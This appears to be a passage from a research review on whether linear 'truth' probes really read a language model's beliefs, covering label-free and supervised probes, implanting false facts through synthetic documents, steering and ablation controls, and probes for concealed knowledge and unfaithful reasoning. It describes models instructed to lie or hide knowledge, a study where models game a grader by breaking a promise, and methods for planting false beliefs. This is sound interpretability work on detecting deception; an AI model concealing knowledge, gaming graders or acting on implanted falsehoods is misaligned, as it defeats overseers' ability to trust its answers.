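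The researchers fitted seven kinds of linear probe to Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. As with Jayabahu's allies and rivals, the right answer and the model's answer match in the fitting data but differ in the test data. Five of the probes were supervised. The other two, CCS and the principal-component method, used labels from Alice's prompts only to choose their orientation.

Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

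gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. Scored against the truth, its AUROC averaged 0.53. The ceiling comes from a probe trained to predict the truth on Alice's prompts, whose AUROC averaged 0.89. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85 on Bob's prompts would therefore recover 89% of the gap (0.32 / 0.36). In a harder version, the researchers fitted the probes only to Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest.

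| Probe | Alice to Bob | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS (label-free) | 66% | 54% |
| Principal component (label-free) | 66% | 54% |

(A difference-in-means probe points from the average activation of false items to that of true ones. Linear discriminant analysis also takes account of how the activations spread around those averages.)

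The label-free probes were the weakest, though 66% still corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77. Their supposed advantage is that researchers can fit them to questions nobody can label. When Mallen and colleagues fitted them to all the prompts, including Bob's hard questions, recovery on those hard questions fell from 54% to 15% for CCS and to 36% for the principal component. Mixing the data introduced a difference between Alice's prompts and Bob's, which may have acted as a distractor.

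The label-free probes were also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, drawing each question's template at random from a varied set reduced CCS's recovery from 67% to −1% and the principal component's from 59% to 6%, while the best supervised probe's fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised the label-free probes' recovery to 52% and 64%, respectively.

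One result favours label-free probes. In later layers, supervised probes that did well on Alice's prompts sometimes switched to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. Label-free probes rarely switched, and their performance on Alice's prompts predicted performance on Bob's fairly well. Mallen and colleagues suggest building this tendency into a supervised method.

It is harder to say what the probes that passed were measuring. Four of the tasks ask for the character's opinion, as in "Does Bob think that Lima is in the Northern hemisphere?" If the model has learned Bob's habits, the correct reply is Bob's answer, so a probe for whether the model believes the whole text should match that answer. CCS recovered 50% of the gap on the hemisphere task and 89% on addition, where the prompt states a sum and then names the character. The wording may explain part of the difference, but the tasks differ in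 many other ways.

Fine-tuning on Alice's prompts is good evidence that the models could work out the right answers, but it doesn't show that they believed those answers while responding as Bob. Nobody tried to change a belief, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe's score rises when a model comes to accept a falsehood.

### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to change a model's beliefs. For each of 24 false facts, they wrote a description of a world in which the fact is true. They had a language model turn each description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with two others: a persuasive system prompt, chosen as the best of 20, and direct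 editing, which changes the weights that link a subject to an attribute.

They judged how deep a belief was by three standards. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depend on the implanted claim without mentioning it. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven, and it should allow for more wear when it estimates a bakery's repair bill. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, or they had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The third standard was whether the model represents the implanted claim the same way it represents true ones.

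Direct editing failed throughout. Prompting passed the tests of generality but often collapsed under challenge. Training on documents usually passed both, though it depended on the kind of fact:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Robust |
| Earlier event, misreported | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Robust |
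| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly robust |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Fragile |

Even when training succeeded, the model could apply the new belief inconsistently. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model may also maintain a trained belief when challenged because it resists changing its answers in general, so a test of robustness should include control claims that the training didn't touch.

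Slocum and colleagues trained supervised truth probes on 200 true and false general-knowledge statements. Except for the most egregious falsehoods, these probes mostly classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false. But they did the same when the falsehood was only in a system prompt, even though prompted models often abandoned it when questioned.

That looks like a failure of discriminant validity, with the probe following whatever the context presents as true. The prompt might also have changed the model's belief while it was in context. Smith and colleagues found that when they told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, they had great difficulty getting it to admit otherwise. When they gave it less plausible roles, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. A prompted model is therefore a poor example of a model known to disbelieve a claim, unless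 there is other evidence that it does.

Anyone using these models to validate a probe has to leave out the third standard and establish the belief from behaviour alone. Slocum and colleagues reasonably counted the probe results as evidence of how deep a belief was, but those results can't also be evidence that the probe works.

Behaviour can also fail to reveal a belief, because people and models act on a belief only when it bears on their goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used synthetic documents to change what models believed about a grader's preferences, then gave them a task in which they could please the grader only by breaking a promise. Over a training run of OpenAI's o3, later versions chose to please the grader more often. An earlier version might have believed the same documents but been less inclined to please the grader. Writing a program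 for an oven is a better test of belief, since nearly any model will try to make the program work.

### One model that accepts whatever its prompt states

Training a new copy for every fact is slow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that believes any fact placed in a marked field of its system prompt. Most training examples put a fact in that field, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. At test time, the field held a fact the model had never trained on.

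Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the field or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, it rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000.

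The belief rate combines accepting a fact with not citing its source, but a model can do one without the other. The original model sometimes accepted the fact but nearly always said where it came from. In a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen, training raised the share of responses that acted on the fact to about 0.9, but the share that did so without citing the prompt was no more than 0.2. That model seems mostly to have been following what it was told.

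Sutradhar and Roger also examined the smaller model's activations with a "Jacobian lens", a method that needs no true/false labels. It estimates which words an activation in a middle layer is pushing the model towards. They counted how many of the top ten were words like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after reading a false fact in the field, the original model averaged 0.534 such words, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. The trained model averaged 0.013 for a false fact and 0.010 for a true one.

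This fits the idea that the trained model no longer registers the fact as false, but training also lowered the count for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to a little over 0.3. The researchers refitted the lens to each trained model and got the same results, so the lens is less likely to have simply stopped working. Across individual facts, however, the count in the trained model was unrelated to whether the model stuck to a fact after two rebuttals (a correlation of 0.03). An instrument can separate two groups perfectly by detecting any difference between them, so a measure of belief should also track differences within each group.

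In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source, even in its reasoning. The belief rate rose, and after this stage the count of falsity words did predict which facts the model would abandon (its correlation with holding on to a fact was −0.37). But Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust, because the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the field. In one failed run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by cutting its reasoning to almost nothing. Likewise, a probe's score would be much weaker evidence of belief once developers had rewarded the model for scoring high on it.

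### Does an artificial belief resemble an ordinary one?

If implanted beliefs have a different form inside the model, a probe could pass a test on implanted beliefs and fail on ordinary ones, or the reverse. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained supervised probes to separate false from true across these facts and 20 others, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes identified the egregious and subtle falsehoods, but missed every invented event dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five false accounts of earlier events.

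Plausible implanted facts therefore resemble ordinary true ones, at least when measured with a linear probe. Implausible ones can be distinguished, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves them. One of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

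A study of a related problem gives a stronger reason for caution. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) studied unfaithful reasoning, which is written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. They constructed one set of examples by giving a model the correct answer and telling it to write a justification. For the other set, they took problems the model had got wrong, hinted at the right answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to it without mentioning the hint. They tested whether supervised probes trained on either set could detect unfaithful reasoning that people had identified in ordinary outputs.

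Probes detected the instructed justifications in all seven models tested, but they did not transfer to the human-labelled examples in either model where the researchers checked. In Llama-3.1-8B, these probes had an average AUROC of 0.431 across layers on unfaithful reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 0.616 for probes trained on the hinted cases. In Qwen-2.5-7B, probes trained on hinted maths problems also failed to transfer, although those trained on hinted logic problems showed a weak effect.

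Angdembay and colleagues conclude that the cleanest way of constructing cases was the least valid. They call the instructed cases the easiest to classify, which is true in the sense that classifying them worked in every model. But in the two models that had both kinds, probes did slightly better on the hinted cases (0.75 against 0.74, and 0.84 against 0.81). They could therefore infer little about transfer in either direction from a high AUROC on constructed cases. The worry for belief probes is that instructed lies are the easiest cases to produce and perhaps the least like the lies that matter.

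### A test for label-free probes

Mallen and colleagues tested label-free probes without installing a belief, and Slocum and colleagues installed beliefs but tested supervised probes. A better test would combine the two. It would have to separate belief from the answer the model is about to give, which is easy to mistake for it. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) found that supervised probes could read the coming "True" or "False" from the middle layers of two models, whether or not the prompt asked for deception. It would also have to separate belief from familiarity, because training on thousands of documents about a claim makes a model bring it up more often. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, the predictions would be:

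| Copy of the model | If the score follows belief | If it follows the answer | If it follows familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Low | Low | Low |
| Trained on documents that assert the claim | High | High | High |
| The same, told to answer "350" | High | Low | High |
| Original, told to answer "450" | Low | High | Low |
| Trained on documents that keep rejecting the claim | Low | Low | High |

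Only a probe that follows belief gets all five right. In each copy, researchers would first confirm the belief with tasks like the oven program, which the instruction about what to answer doesn't cover. They would fit the probe to ordinary contrast pairs, use settled facts to choose its orientation, and apply it unchanged to every copy. They should then refit it with the implanted claims mixed in, because this is closer to how people hope to use label-free probes, and because CCS did badly on the quirky models under this condition.

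The probe should also leave unrelated beliefs alone, which we can check by subtracting any general shift:

net effect = (change in score for implanted claims) − (change in score for unrelated claims)

If a probe's average score rises from 0.1 to 0.8 on implanted claims and from 0.1 to 0.3 on unrelated falsehoods, the net effect is 0.5. But the 0.2 rise on unrelated falsehoods isn't necessarily a probe error. When Sutradhar and Roger trained models on a single false fact each, the average probability the models gave to invented things being real, such as a mineral called orrenite, rose from 0.008 to 0.343. A good belief probe should register that change, so researchers also need to check the model's behaviour on the unrelated claims.

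The number of implanted facts limits how much a successful test can show, however many statements researchers write about each fact. If a probe detected all 20 implanted beliefs, its true detection rate could still plausibly be as low as 86%. That rate would apply only to implanted beliefs that also show in the model's behaviour.

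## Does the model use the direction? Causal evidence

Implanting a belief and then checking the probe's score tests whether beliefs cause scores, as Borsboom requires of a valid measure. It doesn't test Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, which is that the state the probe reads affects what the model does. People often confuse the two claims because the evidence for both is called "causal".

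A probe's direction could respond to belief without affecting the model's output, or it could affect the output but be a poor guide to belief. To find out whether the direction responds to belief, researchers have to change what the model believes and see whether the probe's score follows. To find out whether the model uses the direction, they have to change the activation along it and see whether the output changes. This second experiment can't also show that the direction responds to belief, because changing the activation this way changes the score whatever the direction tracks.

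### Harding's conditions and the wrong uncle

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, such as a word's part of speech:

- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property, so a probe can predict the property from it.
- **Use.** The model uses that information in its task. Reducing it, while leaving other information alone, should make the output worse.
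- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern can be wrong about a particular input. Correcting it should then improve the output.

Suppose a model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect this is because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If we edit the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, and the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, that supports our explanation.

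Levinstein and Herrmann apply these conditions to their example of the uncle who is always wrong about stocks. The forecaster who reverses the uncle's advice makes predictions that carry information about prices, but those predictions fail the condition of use because the uncle buys shares according to his own.

Intervening on the uncle would still have an effect. If we could push his state towards whatever makes the forecaster predict a rise, he would expect a fall and sell. So a large effect is not enough to show that a direction represents belief. The model also has to act as though the statement were true when we push towards "true".

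It is hard to change one property encoded in an activation without disturbing others, because each activation encodes many at once. Harding suggests checking whether the change disturbs the properties that feature in plausible rival explanations, and comparing any disturbance with the effect of random changes of the same size. If researchers can't change one property without changing another, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the model represents. This could easily happen with belief and common opinion.

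*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes the resulting claims less general. This matters for belief because we expect a belief to affect many tasks, but a direction that the model used only when asked "true or false?" could still satisfy Harding's conditions for that task. Herrmann and Levinstein contrast belief with grammar. If we change the activation for "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is" than "are", whereas a belief about umbrellas doesn't imply any single continuation in this way.

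### How steering and ablation work

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. Ablation removes the differences between activations along the direction. For a direction d of length 1, the formulas in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) amount to:

steered activation = activation + dose × d

ablated activation = activation − (score − average score) × d

In the first example of activations and scores, the direction (0.6, 0.8) separated true statements from false ones. The true statements scored 2.8 on average and the false ones 0.5, so a dose of 2.3 moves an average false statement to where an average true one lies. The average of all four scores was 1.65. "Rome is a country" changes as follows:

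| | Activation | Score on (0.6, 0.8) | Score on (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (2, 0) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Steered | (3.38, 1.84) | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Ablated | (2.27, 0.36) | 1.65 | 1.6 |

Steering tests whether changing activations along the direction is enough to change the model's behaviour, and ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the direction. Neither affects scores along directions at right angles to it. After ablation every statement scores 1.65, so later layers can't use this direction to tell true from false. But later layers can write the missing component back, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablated its direction at all 80 layers of a model.

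A large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so these experiments need controls.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random directions, with a push of the same size | Any disturbance of this size would have the effect |
| The direction that promotes an output word | The push only makes the model more likely to say "True" |
| Questions whose answers should stay the same | The push makes the model agree with everything |
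| A direction that failed earlier validation | Removing any fitted direction would have the effect |

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) includes the last of these.

The output-word control matters because directions that favour one output word over another can strongly affect what a model writes. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, studied a small Gemma model that always put formatting marks around its answers in JSON, a data format. Adding the direction that favours an opening brace over those marks removed them from every answer, while 100 random directions and 10 directions for irrelevant pairs of words had no effect.

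Ablating the direction for a word can make a model more accurate. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which Minerva-7B seemed to suppress the true answer. Ablating the direction for the false answer's word corrected 11 of the 25 answers and made 3 worse. Ablating a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the true word's direction corrected none. If we saw only the 11 corrections, we might think the experiment had found a direction for truth.

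A random control is harder to match to an ablation than to a push, where it only needs to be the same size. In a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a random direction carries on average 1/4,096 of the total variance, and a direction that separates true from false usually carries much more. Ablating a random direction therefore removes very little. A fairer control would ablate a direction with the same variance as the one being tested. Even so, in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, ablating a random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but hardly changed the number of answers that derailed. Ablating the fitted direction reduced that number from 21 to 9 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other.

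### Making LLaMA-2 treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran the best-known interventions on truth directions. To find which activations to change, they first gave LLaMA-2 the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true. Replacements at the end of the statement, in the early and middle layers, moved the answer towards "TRUE". Those activations come after the whole statement but before the model's answer, so they might encode whether the model classifies the statement as true.

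Next, they fitted probes to activations at that point and pushed along each probe's direction. The fitting data included statements about cities, but the test statements gave the meanings of Spanish words. The researchers measured the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" and calculated, for false statements,

effect = (gap after the push − gap before) / (gap for real true statements − gap before)

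Suppose the gap is −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. A push that raises the gap for false statements to 0.5 has an effect of 1.1 / 1.4, or 0.79. An effect of 1 means that the model labels false statements as true with the same confidence as it does true ones.

| Fitting data and method | False to true, 13B | True to false, 13B | False to true, 70B | True to false, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
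| Cities and negations, difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

CCS is the only label-free method here, although the researchers had to know which statements negated each other to form its pairs. Its direction clearly affected the answers, but in the 13-billion-parameter model it had much less effect than the difference in means, even though the two classified the Spanish statements about equally accurately. When fitted on statements comparing the sizes of numbers, CCS had effects of only 0.08 and 0.17 in that model. We therefore can't infer from a direction's accuracy how strongly it will steer the model. One reason may be that logistic regression tilts its direction to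 avoid interference from other features, which improves classification but turns the direction away from the feature itself.

The last row is the most important for validity. Marks and Tegmark built that direction from text with no factual content, half of which ended in a likely word and half in an unlikely one. It did badly as a truth probe, scoring below chance on some datasets. Yet steering with it made the model treat false statements as true nearly as well as steering with the best truth direction did. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements. The correlation was −0.89 on negated Spanish statements. Steering those would be a better test, because a push towards "likely" should have the opposite effect from a push towards "true".

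*MURANO* (2026) reproduced the strongest result in the smaller model, with effects of 0.88 and 0.98 compared with the original 0.85 and 0.97. The finding is therefore solid, but its interpretation is less certain. The model's task was to say whether a statement was true, so the intervention may have changed only the answer it was about to give. Marks and Tegmark also say that simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish truth from common belief.

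### Directions that detect but don't steer

Some later experiments found information that the model didn't seem to use in the expected way. Galeone and colleagues asked their Gemma model about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a supervised probe separated the two perfectly. But when they added the difference between the average activations for real and invented things to the model's activations, the model invented more answers instead of fewer.

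A second direction, based on cautious and confident opening words, also separated real from invented things almost perfectly. Adding it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%, without making the model refuse any of 50 questions about real things. The two directions were nearly at right angles (cosine 0.11). Different directions can detect the same thing, so if one fails to steer the model, that doesn't show that the model ignores the information. A model might also register that Norlandia is unfamiliar and answer anyway, because refusing depends on its aims as well as its beliefs.

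In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared general and specialised supervised truth directions. They fitted the general directions to many domains at once, including definitions, facts, ethics and sycophantic lies. The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate across domains in a 70-billion-parameter Llama. They then removed the general directions and fitted specialised ones, each of which worked in only one domain. Finally, they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,024 factual questions and measured how much more probable the correct answer was than a wrong one of the same type.

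On average, the specialised directions raised that ratio by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specialised ones, and that only the specialised ones affect the output. This adds some causal evidence to the earlier worry about assembled "universal" directions. They also point out that the general direction includes sycophancy, and that the sycophancy direction made the answers even worse.

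The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. This is discouraging for Harding's condition of misrepresentation, under which correcting a mistaken representation should improve the output. But the steering didn't test that condition directly, because Ying and colleagues added the same vector throughout the text rather than changing how the model represented one particular claim. If a direction marks statements as true, it isn't obvious how marking all of them as true should affect the output.

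### A concealed-information test

A concealed-information test shows a suspect a detail of the crime among plausible decoys. A stronger response to the real detail suggests that the suspect recognises it. Dingeto adapted this test to multiple-choice questions, using the wrong options as decoys.

The method records the activation at the last token of each option. For every question in the fitting set, it subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from the activation of the correct one, and averages these differences to get a direction. On a new question, the method treats the option that scores highest along this direction as the one the model recognises.

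Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it needs no honest copy of the model and no outside collection of labelled statements. But the main version still needs labels, because it uses questions that the model answers correctly when nothing pushes it to lie. As few as ten such questions were enough. Another version subtracts each question's average activation from the activations for its options and takes a principal component. Fitting this version requires no correct answers, but labels helped to choose the component. It was 81.2% accurate on a set of general exam questions, compared with 82.5% for the main version.

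Dingeto told eight models to hide what they knew. The main version picked out the correct option 70% to 87% of the time, compared with 28% to 40% on questions the models couldn't answer and 25% by chance.

The probe that scored 0.985 by using the model's output was tested on questions with only two options. The opposite of a lie was always correct, so the probe could get the right answer by reversing the one the model was about to give. Dingeto therefore used questions with more than two options, and fitted the direction to honest answers before testing it on concealed ones. The new method passed this test.

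Dingeto also tested whether the score depends on what the model knows, using unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge. One method, RMU, lowered recognition in Gemma-2-9B from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions the model had never known. This is evidence for Borsboom's condition, because the intervention targeted the knowledge and the score fell. However, RMU works by disrupting the activations for the content it targets, so it may have disrupted the measurement rather than removed the knowledge. NPO, a method that doesn't target activations directly, produced a similar drop in a Qwen model, from 0.85 to 0.38. Training that targeted only cybersecurity lowered recognition to 0.34 on that subject, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

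For the steering test, Dingeto added the direction to the activations of one wrong option. Gemma then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for 150 random directions and never for the direction that promotes the option's letter. In another model, Phi-4, the figure was 12.2%. The letter control is probably weaker than it looks, because a push towards saying "C" should matter most where the model is about to answer, not back where it reads the options. Ablation, with a control matched for variance, did not establish that the model needs the direction. (Training a model against a readout like this one can spoil it.)

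Dingeto concludes that the model uses the direction, and the comparison with random directions supports that. It is less clear what the direction represents, because the correct option in the fitting data was always the one the model would choose when honest. The tests on concealed answers make it unlikely that the direction only marks the answer the model is about to give. It could still mark the option that an examiner would count as correct. Such a direction would also persist when the model conceals its answer, weaken after unlearning, and move the model toward an option when its activations are pushed along it.

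### What a steering effect rules out

If a direction passes the controls, it has a causal effect on the model's output. This rules out the possibility that it merely accompanies belief, for example as a by-product of earlier computations that no later layer uses. But the direction could still represent something other than belief that the model uses. It could represent what the model should say, like the prescribed answer in Jayabahu's game, or the view of a character the model is playing.

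Beliefs combine with aims, and this offers a way to separate belief from the prescribed answer. Suppose we push "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end:

| What the direction carries | Asked whether it is true | Told to lie about it | Asked what to take out in the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief | "No" | "Yes" | Something else |
| The answer it should give | "No" | "No" | An umbrella |
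| Nothing the model uses | "Yes" | "No" | An umbrella |

A liar who comes to believe that umbrellas don't work will say that they do. So the push should have opposite effects on honest and lying answers if the direction represents belief, and the same effect on both if it represents the answer to give. The steering experiments on truth described above used ordinary factual questions, which correspond to the first column, where the expected effect is the same under both interpretations.

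A direction that represents a character's view could produce every result in the first row while the model stays in character. To distinguish it from a belief direction, we would keep the push in place, end the role-play and ask the practical question again. A direction that represents common opinion is harder to rule out, because the model may rely on common opinion in its own decisions. We would need to test statements on which the model's other behaviour shows that it disagrees with most people. We also have to make each comparison in the context where the probe will be used, because a direction's effect on the output can change during a conversation.

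A failed steering attempt is harder to interpret. The push may have been too small, at the wrong layer, or so large that it moved the activation outside its usual range. Ablation can leave the output unchanged because another direction carries the same information. Ying and colleagues found several orthogonal general truth directions, each accurate in many domains, so a model could still use the others after one was removed.

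There is much less causal evidence for label-free directions. Marks and Tegmark steered with CCS, but Dingeto's steering used the direction built from known answers. Steering could still help researchers choose a label-free probe's orientation. They could shift a statement's activations towards one end of the direction and see whether the model becomes more likely to accept the statement. This needs no human labels, but it gives the right orientation only if the model answers honestly.
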